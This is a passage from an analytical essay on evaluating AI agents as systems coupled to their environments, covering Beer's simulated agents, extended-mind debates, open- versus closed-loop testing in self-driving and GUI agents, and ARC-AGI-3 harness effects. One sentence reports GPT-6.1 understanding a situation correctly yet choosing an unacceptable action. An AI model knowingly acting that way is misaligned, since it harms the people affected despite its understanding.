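When $A$ is small, the swing comes to rest. At a certain value of $A$, the resting state becomes unstable and a steady back-and-forth motion replaces it, a change called a *Hopf bifurcation*. As $A$ increases further, the motion takes twice as long to repeat, then twice as long again, and so on until it becomes chaotic. The swing then loops over the top, sometimes quickly and sometimes slowly.

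Pak and colleagues then gave the neural and bodily variables a spatial extent, so that activity could diffuse along a strip of tissue. Diffusion drains activity from the point on the strip that drives the body, so the swing needs stronger coupling to start moving and even stronger coupling to become chaotic. Moving that point towards an end of the strip, where activity is fixed at zero, has a similar effect. The thresholds thus depend on the agent's internal structure as well as on the coupling. Near a threshold, a slight increase in $A$ can determine whether the swing stops or keeps moving, while the same increase elsewhere may have little effect.

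### Is the environment part of the mind?

Some philosophers draw a larger conclusion from work like Beer's. In *Mind/body problems?*, de Pinedo and Noble observe that his analysis found no circle or diamond detectors inside the agent, and nothing resembling an internal representation of either shape. They urge him to abandon the idea that cognition happens inside the head. In their view, knowledge and meaning, like perception and action, are features of the coupled system.

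Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008) that something can interact closely with a cognitive process without being part of it. The *coupling-constitution fallacy*, as they call it, is to infer from the interaction that the thing is part of the process. In one of their examples, the metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room's temperature changes, and its bending controls the air conditioner that changes the temperature. The strip and the room affect each other, but the bending happens only in the strip. Adams and Aizawa think that anyone who wants to extend cognition into the environment first needs an account of what makes a process cognitive. Their own account requires representations whose meaning does not derive from other people's conventions, which rules out the writing in a notebook.

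Anthony Chemero (2009), in *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science*, defends the wider view by appealing to nonlinear coupling. If agent and environment influence each other nonlinearly, their joint behaviour is not a sum of separate contributions. He argues that they form one system that cannot be decomposed, so cognition cannot be confined to a separate inner process. Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth offered their one-neuron robots as support for this kind of reply.

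This reply depends on the premise that nonlinear two-way coupling prevents decomposition, and Beer's agent is a counterexample. Zednik acknowledges that the more the parts affect one another, the harder it becomes to say what each contributes. But Beer divided his nonlinear system into agent and environment, described how each responds to the other, and showed how the two together produce scanning. Zednik therefore counts Beer's account as a mechanistic explanation, the same general kind that biologists give when they explain an organ by its parts. He leaves open how far Beer's methods will scale to larger and more realistic systems.

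But Zednik does not side with Adams and Aizawa. He argues that the boundary of a mechanism depends on what one wants to explain. Studying the agent is enough to explain how it turns sensory input into motor output. Explaining scanning requires including the falling object, so the mechanism extends into the environment. Adams and Aizawa could grant this and still deny that every part of the mechanism is cognitive. Decomposing the system therefore refutes one reply to their objection but does not settle where the mind ends.

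Some whole-system accounts do not identify any parts. Zednik's example is Scott Kelso's account of how people wag their two index fingers. They can do it in mirror symmetry or in parallel, like windscreen wipers, but above a certain speed the parallel motion gives way to the mirrored one. One equation describes the phase difference $\varphi$ between the fingers:

$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = -a\sin\varphi - 2b\sin 2\varphi,$$

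where $b/a$ falls as the fingers speed up. A small deviation from parallel motion ($\varphi=\pi$) changes at the rate $a-4b$, so it dies out only if $b/a$ is greater than 1/4. A deviation from mirrored motion ($\varphi=0$) changes at the rate $-a-4b$ and always dies out. The equation predicts the switch, but it contains no nerves or muscles and cannot show when it would cease to apply. A success rate from an end-to-end trial of an AI agent has the same limitation, since it does not show which changes to the agent or its environment would alter the result.

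Clark admires Beer's analysis but worries that it erases the important distinction between influences on what an agent believes and other influences on what it does. Beer describes neurons, body and environment in one mathematical language, which lets him combine them freely but does not separate these two kinds of influence. Clark imagines someone who reads a "Do Not Flush" sign on a faulty toilet, understands it, and flushes anyway. Similarly, a child playing a video game with circles and diamonds may know that a move is wrong while making it. Beer's agent cannot make this mistake, because it has no judgement apart from its movements. Language models apparently can, as when GPT-6.1 answered every factual question about a situation correctly and still chose an unacceptable action. A coupled trial that scored only the outcome would not distinguish this from a failure to understand the situation.

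### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People often conflate three claims when arguing about coupling. The *causal claim* is that the environment helps cause the agent's behaviour. The *constitution claim* is that the environment is part of the agent's mind. The *prediction claim* is that predicting the behaviour requires studying the agent and environment together.

Everyone in the dispute accepts that a model's tools and environment affect what it does, but this causal claim is too weak to justify coupled tests. For example, temperature affects how fast a cricket chirps, but chirp rates measured at different temperatures in a laboratory can predict how fast it chirps outdoors.

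The constitution claim and the prediction claim can each be true without the other. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook, and argues that the notebook is part of his memory. Even if that is right, someone who had read the notebook and knew that Otto relied on it could predict which street he would walk to without ever seeing him use it. Conversely, two boxers react to each other so quickly that watching them train separately may be a poor guide to the fight, but nobody concludes that one boxer is part of the other's mind.

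An argument about evaluation depends only on the prediction claim. Even if files and websites lie outside an agent's mind, as Adams and Aizawa argue, the agent may still fail in ways that fixed questions would not reveal. If their opponents are right, that is still no reason to run a coupled test where fixed questions already predict the result. The constitution claim might affect how much credit a model deserves for what its tools accomplish, but evaluators can avoid that question by reporting results for the configured system.

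Taken literally, the prediction claim is too strong even for Beer's agent, because anyone with the sixteen equations can calculate what will happen. It is more useful to ask how precisely and for how long one can predict the whole system from a given set of measurements on a part, and the answer is a matter of degree.

### Systems that are nearly separable

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes systems whose parts can be studied separately, within limits. A system is *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. Simon's example is a building with well-insulated outer walls, moderately insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature is uneven at first, the cubicles within a room reach nearly the same temperature in hours, while the rooms take days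 to even out. Over a few hours, one can predict the temperatures in a room while ignoring the other rooms. Over several days, the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures. The locust's flight circuit resembles this long-run case, since its normal rate depends on the receptors' firing but not on the exact timing.

The pair of decaying units solved earlier, $x'=-x+ay$ and $y'=bx-y$, shows how the errors grow. If $a$ and $b$ are positive, $x$ starts at 1 and $y$ at 0, then

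$$x(t)=e^{-t}\cosh(\sqrt{ab}\,t).$$

An investigator who studied only the first unit would predict $e^{-t}$. The true value is larger by a factor of $\cosh(\sqrt{ab}\,t)$, which starts at 1 and grows with time. With weak coupling, $a=b=0.1$, the factor is 1.005 at $t=1$ and 1.54 at $t=10$. With stronger coupling, $a=b=2$, it is 1.02 at $t=0.1$ and 3.8 at $t=1$. Because the factor depends only on $\sqrt{ab}\,t$, doubling the coupling strength halves the time for which a prediction from the isolated unit remains accurate.

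These equations are linear, so strong coupling can make a prediction based on one part fail even without nonlinearity. A weak nonlinear influence may be safe to ignore for a while, though for less time if the part is chaotic and amplifies small disturbances. Chemero's appeal to nonlinearity therefore does not identify which systems an investigator must test whole, and the strength of the coupling and the length of the prediction matter more directly.

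Errors that are small at first can still lead to opposite outcomes. If $\sqrt{ab}$ is 0.9, both units decay to zero, but if it is 1.1, they grow without limit. The values of $x$ in the two cases differ by only about 16 percent at $t=1$, so a short trial could easily miss the difference in outcome.

An investigator also cannot tell from the task alone how much an agent will depend on its surroundings. In his talk on brain-body-environment systems, Beer described agents that evolved to compare two objects falling one after the other, and to catch the second only if it was smaller than the first. Some evolved a largely disembodied strategy and others a strongly embodied one. For instance, one agent might store the first object's size in the activity of a neuron, while another might store it in the position where the agent came to rest. Both could get perfect scores, but pushing them sideways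 after the first object fell and before the second did would make only the second agent lose the stored size.

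## Whether a language model agent is coupled in the same sense

Step 2 of the argument is that a model in a scaffold is coupled to its environment the way Beer's agents are coupled to theirs. We can check this by listing everything that changes while an agent works and what each change depends on.

### The agent loop in equations

The loop written out earlier had a context $c_t$, an environment state $e_t$ and a rule $T$ for how the environment changes. With the contents of the scaffold's memory files, $m_t$, included, and a scaffold that carries out every action the model proposes, one full step is

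$$a_t \sim M_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t),$$

$$e_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid e_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = O(e_{t+1}),$$

$$(c_{t+1}, m_{t+1}) = H(c_t, m_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

The last line adds the scaffold's program, $H$, which builds the next context and memory from the old ones, the action and the observation $o_{t+1}$. The weights, $\theta$, have no time subscript because they stay constant during a run. Everything that changes is in the context, the memory files or the environment. When the agent in the opening example restored its original mistake, a file changed but the weights did not.

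These equations have the same form as Weinstein's step-by-step version of Beer's framework, with randomness added. The context and memory correspond to the agent's internal state. The agent's changes depend on the environment's state and vice versa, which is all the definition of coupling requires. In this formal sense, step 2 is true of any agent whose actions affect what it observes later. This includes an agent that can only read from a search engine, because its query determines which results appear in its next context.

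Zhang and colleagues, who argue that developers should disclose the harness behind every score, use nearly the same equations. They stress that the model keeps nothing from one step to the next except what the scaffold puts into the context, so only the model and scaffold together have a state that can be coupled to anything. They also claim that recovery from errors is a property of the scaffold, and that switching to a better model does not improve the response to an error. This does not follow from the equations, because even when the scaffold puts an error message into the context, the next action still depends on how the model responds to it. Recovery therefore depends on both the scaffold and the model, just as growth in the pair of units solved earlier depended on the product of both connections.

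### What a model-alone evaluation leaves out

A model-alone evaluation uses only the first equation. The tester chooses contexts from some collection $D$ and estimates the average error

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}[\ell(c)],$$

where $\ell(c)$ is the chance that the model responds wrongly to context $c$. In a live run, the average is over a different collection, the contexts that the loop itself produces. The model's response to any given context is the same in both cases, but the contexts are not.

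Engineers call the first kind of test *open-loop* and the second *closed-loop*. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop tests need few resources and are reproducible, but cannot measure how errors accumulate or whether the system recovers from them.

The loop's behaviour is still predictable in principle. Given the scaffold's code, the environment's rules and a table of the model's response to every possible context, an evaluator could calculate the probability of every possible run. Similarly, an investigator who knows how each decaying unit responds to input can work out what a pair of them will do.

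The table is too large to test in full. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ possible contexts of just 1,000 tokens. Agents often work with much longer ones. A run visits only a tiny fraction of the possible contexts, and the model, the scaffold and the environment together determine which ones. When the environment is a live website or a human customer, nobody has its rules either. In practice, a model-alone evaluation is informative to the extent that the tester's contexts resemble those the agent will reach.

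### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how badly an open-loop test can underestimate a system's mistakes. In imitation learning, a system learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Suppose it chooses wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert encountered. Once it acts for itself, a mistake can lead to a situation the expert never encountered, where it is likely to make more mistakes because its training is less applicable. Over a task of $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to $T^2\varepsilon$.

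The worst case is easy to calculate. Suppose the system gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The chance that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, so the expected number of mistakes is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon T^2$$

when $\varepsilon T$ is small. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the system makes about 0.055 mistakes on average in a 10-step task and 4.9 in a 100-step task. If it recovered after each mistake, the figures would be 0.01 and 0.1. The open-loop error rate is the same in all four cases.

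How much harm a mistake does depends on the task. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) considered a system with error rate $\varepsilon$, measured in the situations the system itself reaches. They showed that if a single mistake adds at most $u$ to the task loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the total added loss over $T$ steps is at most $uT\varepsilon$. A mistyped command that only produces an error message has a small $u$. Deleting the only copy of a file may make $u$ as large as the loss from failing the rest of the task. As a remedy, they proposed letting the system act, asking the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, adding the answers to the training data and repeating.

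Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that quadratic growth can be avoided. They trained the system with a loss based on the probability it gave to the expert's action, the same kind of loss that developers use to train language models on text. If the expert is deterministic and the system uses the same parameters at every step, then for a given number of demonstrations, the upper bound on how far the system can fall short of the expert grows only linearly with the length of the task. Quadratic growth can still occur if the expert acts randomly or each step has its own parameters. Their result concerns how much data a system needs to learn well, so an evaluator who knows only the error rate on the expert's path must still allow for Ross and Bagnell's worst case.

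Language models can show a related effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. Each turn named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less often the model handled turn 100 correctly, even though the researchers scored only that turn's addition, not the total it started from. Larger models were just as susceptible, but models that reasoned before answering were not.

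The last finding contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim about recovery, since changing the model changed the response to errors while the task and its format stayed the same. The experiment is also relevant to step 4, because Sinha and colleagues found the effect with an open-loop test, in which they wrote the faulty histories themselves. They could do this because they already suspected that a model's past errors would matter.

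In a follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a counter by writing it down and reading it back at every step. Inserting blocks of text into the context damaged the counter far more than it damaged the models' handling of the current item. A test that scored only how models handled single items would have missed most of this damage.

### Driving on recordings and driving for real

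Self-driving research allows direct comparisons between the two kinds of test, because the same network can predict an expert's steering from recorded images and steer a simulated car. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks and tested them in a simulated town they had not seen in training. Among the better half, the correlation between squared steering error on recorded driving and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 in size. Two networks had similar prediction errors, but one crashed on every trip while the other completed most of them. The first had made a large, brief error in a turn, which barely affected its average error.

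Leaving out the weaker half probably lowered the correlation, since the remaining networks differed less. Codevilla and colleagues raised it to 0.77 by adding recorded images from cameras angled 30 degrees to each side, though the test was still open-loop. The side images resemble what a car would see after drifting off course, so they test the network in situations that its own mistakes might produce.

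*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison with 82 network variants on longer and harder routes. Two measures that had worked relatively well for Codevilla and colleagues correlated at 0.22 and 0.56 with a driving score that also counted collisions and traffic violations. Giving more weight to errors where the network was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69.

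The choice of measure can matter even more than this. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for several driving systems. Distance from the recorded path was a poor predictor of closed-loop performance. Of seven systems, the one that stayed closest to the path had the second-lowest score when it drove. Another open-loop score simulates four seconds of the planned motion and checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. It ranked eight systems almost as closed-loop driving did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The main exception was a cautious system that fell from third place to fifth because the closed-loop test penalised slow driving. Eight systems is a small sample, but the result suggests that a well-designed open-loop test can sometimes replace much of the closed-loop testing.

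Open-loop tests can also favour the wrong type of system. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that learned planners predicted recorded driving well, but a simple rule-based planner scored highest when the planners had to drive. The comparison may have been unfair, because the simulated traffic followed rules like those of the winning planner. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) also found that a rule-based planner more than twenty years old drove better than the best learned ones.

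### When a recorded path understates an agent

Open-loop tests flattered the systems in these driving results, but they can also be too harsh. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that such tests often penalise valid alternatives to the recorded action. Tests of agents that operate phones and computers have the same problem. In *UItron* (2025), the same models consistently scored higher in live use than on recordings, where any departure from the recorded action counted as failing the whole task. *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks for older adults, gives a similar explanation for its lower offline scores, though its live and recorded tasks differed.

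A recorded test can still rank agents well when tasks are short. *OpenCUA* (2025) tested computer-operating agents on recorded tasks that accept several correct actions at some steps. The share of steps an agent got right correlated strongly with its success on live tasks limited to 15 steps. The limit matters because it leaves the agent little time to notice a mistake and recover.

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise between recorded and live tests. When the model's action matches the recorded one, the test adds the model's own reasoning to the history the model receives at the next step. Otherwise, the test goes back to the recording. Across six models, this predicted live success better than the ordinary recorded test did. However, it cannot test recovery from mistakes, because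 it never shows the model the screen that its own wrong action would have opened.

### The same planner in two loops

The clearest evidence that the loop itself matters comes from *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which kept the driving planner fixed and changed how the simulator carried out its plans. In one version, a controller tried to follow the plan with a car that obeyed simplified physics. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car directly to its planned position and reported the planned speed as its actual speed. Every half second, the planner received the new situation and made another plan.

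Zhu and colleagues compared each planner before and after extra training, usually reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score). The extra training raised the driving score of one planner, Qwen-Drive, from 0.70 to 0.83 with the controller but lowered it from 0.79 to 0.40 under playback. Two other planners also improved with the controller and got worse under playback, while another two improved under both.

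Each planner's first plan was identical in the two versions. When Zhu and colleagues kept Qwen-Drive's first plan fixed and allowed no replanning, switching versions changed the trained planner's score by only 0.005. The large differences appeared only when the consequences of one plan became part of the input to the next.

Earlier playback runs suggest how this happened. About 83 percent of the trained planner's plans included slowing down, but each new plan tended to set a higher speed than the previous plan had set for the same moment, by about 2.2 metres per second on average. The car could therefore keep going fast even though most plans included slowing down. Zhu and colleagues have not established that this caused the reversal, but it illustrates how outputs that each look reasonable can add up to bad behaviour.

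### A fixed model that can run any algorithm

A result from the theory of computation is the closest formal parallel to an ability that appears only when a part joins a larger system. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) begins with a deterministic language model that reads inputs of limited length. The model has finitely many possible inputs, so it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Such a machine cannot, for example, check whether the brackets match in an arbitrarily long formula, because it cannot track an unlimited number of open brackets.

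Schuurmans connected a language model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory that it could read from and write to. With a specific set of prompts and no change to the weights, the combination could exactly simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any algorithm given enough time and memory.

However, the added ability does not have to come from a separate tool. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) proves that an unaided model can do the same if it can keep writing indefinitely and read back what it wrote, using its own output as memory. In both cases the model is part of a loop with unlimited storage, which no real agent has.

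Confirming the new ability does not require a test of the whole system either. The machine that Schuurmans simulated has 15 states and two symbols, so it has at most 30 rules. If evaluators confirmed that the model applies each rule correctly and that the memory works, they could deduce what the whole system can do.

### Differences from an animal in its environment

Language model agents are therefore coupled in the formal sense, but they differ from animals and Beer's simulated agents in ways that affect how an evaluator should test them.

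An agent works in discrete steps. In *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"*, Jaeger (2020) contrasts brains, which exchange signals with their surroundings continuously, with digital computers, which ignore new input while they work on a task. The environment may change while a model is composing its answer, but the model cannot respond until the next step. The agent and its environment therefore can't adjust to each other continuously, as two boxers do, and theorems about smooth systems don't apply directly. The two are still coupled, however, and the evaluator can examine the model's complete and exact input at every step.

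Evaluators can also reset many of an agent's environments, whereas nobody can return an animal to an earlier moment in its life. In *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026), the test software restored the phone's apps to the required state and returned to the home screen before each run, so every agent began under the same conditions. Resetting makes closed-loop tests much easier to repeat and compare, but it cannot undo some of an agent's actions, such as sending an email that a customer has already read.

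An animal's nervous system comes with one body, so it is usually clear what the whole system is. Developers can easily swap a language model's scaffold, and the same model may run in hundreds, including some written after the evaluation. Weinstein's warning that a new limb changes the equations applies each time a developer adds a tool. These changes are a reason not to simply tell evaluators to test the whole system, because a result for one combination may not hold for the next.

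The most helpful difference for testing the model alone is that evaluators can query it at will. An isolated ganglion loses the signals it normally receives from the body, but a model needs only the complete context, because it carries nothing else over between steps. An evaluator can copy the context from any point in a live run, including any reasoning the provider has retained, and sample the model's next action a hundred times. Once a run has produced the context in which a faulty decision occurred, evaluators can therefore study that decision with the model alone.

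### Training a model inside its scaffold

Evolution fits an animal's nervous system to its body, much as the evolutionary algorithm fitted the networks of Beer's agents to their sensors and motors. Developers can do something similar by training a model with reinforcement learning inside a scaffold, rewarding it when the two together complete a task. The model may come to rely on that scaffold's tools, error messages and way of summarising earlier steps. If so, testing the model alone or in an unfamiliar scaffold could underestimate its capabilities, just as tests with recorded partners underestimated robots that had evolved with live ones.

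The driving experiment offers some support for this analogy. Two of the three planners that reversed were trained on scores from a simulator that follows plans with a controller, and their gains disappeared under playback. But another planner trained on the same kind of score improved with both the controller and playback, so training inside one loop does not always make a system's gains depend on that loop.

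## What memory and feedback add to the same model

Step 3 of the argument is that coupling changes capabilities or risks enough to matter to decisions. The most direct way to measure such a change is to keep the model fixed and vary one part of the loop. In 2026, evaluators did this with memory (what the scaffold carries over from one step to the next), the feedback an agent gets on its work, and the number of tokens it may spend.

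### Puzzle games without instructions

The memory experiments used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks of machine intelligence. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, which changes only when the player takes an action, such as pressing one of five keys, clicking a cell or undoing the last move. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced, so a player who forgets a rule has to discover it again.

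The score depends on how few actions the player needs, as *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains. If a typical successful human finished a level in $h$ actions and the agent took $a$, the agent's score for the level is

$$S = \left[\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2.$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 percent, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so that in a five-level game the last is worth five times as much as the first. Private reasoning does not count as an action, so a model can think for as long as its settings allow without losing points. Because the scoring squares efficiency, an agent scores three times as high as one that completes the same levels but takes about 1.7 times as many actions.

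ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them completed. On that basis it says that humans can solve every game, though a typical person does not solve them all. OpenAI later estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

ARC Prize deliberately kept its scaffold simple. It told the model in a short prompt that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would be carried over to the next turn. The model had no tools, but it could write notes to itself in its replies. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5 percent.

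### Keeping the reasoning

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. The score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. ARC Prize had already published a replay study, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts in the same way. It reported the results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

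OpenAI's models reason privately before they reply. In training and in OpenAI's own products, that reasoning stays in the context as the task goes on. ARC Prize's scaffold discarded it after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost its early observations too.

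OpenAI changed both features. Its scaffold kept the reasoning and, when the history grew too long, summarized old material instead of cutting it (*compaction*). In the equations for the agent loop, this changed only $H$, the program that builds the next context from the last one. The weights, the games and the possible actions stayed the same. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. It gained by completing more levels as well as by making fewer moves. In one game where no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, it completed all six.

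OpenAI describes the benefits of retained reasoning and compaction separately but gives a score only for the two together. The gain might come almost entirely from the retained reasoning, or compaction might matter only when there is reasoning worth summarising. Settling this would require two more runs, each with only one of the changes.

On the same set of games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. People often quote the starting point as 7.8 percent, but that is an official score, which ARC Prize computes on 55 separate *semi-private* games that it shows only to the companies whose models it tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3 percent with both the 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.2 percent, so both comparisons mix different games as well as different scaffolds.

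The difference between the sets is also hard to correct for, because the *ARC-AGI-3* report describes the public games as materially easier, while ARC Prize's later testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores with the official scaffold fit the report's description.

### The same comparison by ARC Prize

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran a similar comparison on the semi-private games with OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra. Unlike OpenAI, ARC Prize had no obvious interest in finding a higher score for the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the plain scaffold the Standard harness. The alternative, the Provider Adapter harness, preserves the model's reasoning between turns and uses compaction. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

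| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter harness added 45 percentage points at high effort and 80 at low effort. Better memory also removed most of the benefit of extra reasoning. The best and worst effort settings were 45 points apart in the Standard harness but about 3 points apart in the Provider Adapter harness, a difference small enough that it may be chance, since ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run without averaging. As The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra did far better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard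 harness.

The harness with the better scores also cost less to run. At high effort, the run cost about $19,000 with that harness and $41,000 with the Standard one. A model that has to work out the game again on every turn repeats the same reasoning, which adds to the cost.

The table shows one odd result in the Standard harness, where Astra scored twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. A possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model on low effort may do some of it in private reasoning, which the harness discards. ARC Prize has not tested this, and a single run at each setting is weak evidence for any explanation.

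Even the Standard harness gave Astra some memory, because its notes were carried forward. Astra used them well, developing a compact shorthand for each game, with entries such as a reminder to extend one coloured mechanism to length three, then retract another to length two. The experiment therefore compares Astra's own notes with a fuller record of its reasoning, and Astra did worse with only the notes.

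Both tests were coupled evaluations, because the agent's moves changed the game in both harnesses. But they produced very different results for the same model. Even an evaluator who follows the advice to test the whole system can badly underestimate it by giving the agent a poorer memory than it will have in use.

### Which score should count

ARC Prize used a plain scaffold because it wanted to measure how well a model copes with something new, and a scaffold built by people who know the games can contain part of the solution. In an early trial, researchers built scaffolds around three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried them on the rest. With one of these scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. ARC Prize concluded that such scores partly measure the ingenuity of the scaffold's designers. It also wanted to compare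 all companies' models through the same interface, and it argued that a future general intelligence should manage with one this simple.

The two settings that OpenAI enabled are not specific to ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said that general settings any customer can use are fair, but scaffolds that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format remain off limits. He acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings could make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable as long as evaluators report the settings and the cost.

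ARC Prize now publishes separately labelled results from both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models using the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it.

But an identical interface can disadvantage some models more than others. If one company trains its model to rely on retained reasoning and another trains its model to write thorough notes, a scaffold that keeps only notes will hurt the first model more. A ranking under the Standard harness would then partly reflect how closely each model's training happened to match the harness. Scores under the Provider Adapter harness also reflect the quality of each company's memory software. This matters little to a customer who will use that software anyway, but it is a problem for a researcher who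 wants to compare the networks.

The boundary between model and scaffold may shift. The *ARC-AGI-3* report predicts that the best general ideas from independent scaffolds will move behind the interfaces that companies sell as models. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

A widely repeated comparison put GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 percent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Both scores come from the semi-private games, but The Next Web warns that they are not from the same test. With the Standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7 percent, about 55 points above Sol's. The remaining 37 points came with the change of harness. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent. The list does not identify the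 harness behind each score, so it cannot show how these models would compare if their notes were their only memory.

ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, comes close to being a cheaper test of the model alone. The model receives a puzzle and returns an answer, without making any moves. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 and GPT-6 scored 95.0. Nobody could have told from these nearly equal scores how far apart the three would be on the games. The test also could not have shown the effect of discarding reasoning, because a one-step puzzle has no earlier reasoning to discard. A more informative static test would stop a game halfway and ask the model for its next move, once with its earlier reasoning in the context and once without, but somebody would still have to play the first half of the game.

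### Larger budgets

A scaffold also limits how long an agent can work. The evaluator usually sets a budget in tokens and counts the task as failed if the agent runs out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied how much these limits matter.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks and added data on ten models from two sets of hacking tasks. They used one simple scaffold for the five benchmarks and ran every task five times under each condition. Agents had budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, or up to 100 million for hacking tasks. The scaffold summarised old context when it grew too long and let the agent submit an answer, reconsider and submit again. A run on a pass-or-fail task counted as a success if any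 submission was correct.

The gains over the largest commonly used budget varied widely. The table shows the gains averaged over the six models, in percentage points for every benchmark except HealthBench, where they are in points on its own scale.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
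| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems. Evaluators already use large budgets on the two software benchmarks, so the small gains there do not show that agents would do as well with small ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this work for a general audience, reports that performance on these two benchmarks rose by about 25 percent between 1 and 10 million tokens.

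On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the benchmark's usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, but they also allow that the scaffold may have suited the task badly or that the automated grader may have failed to detect further improvement.

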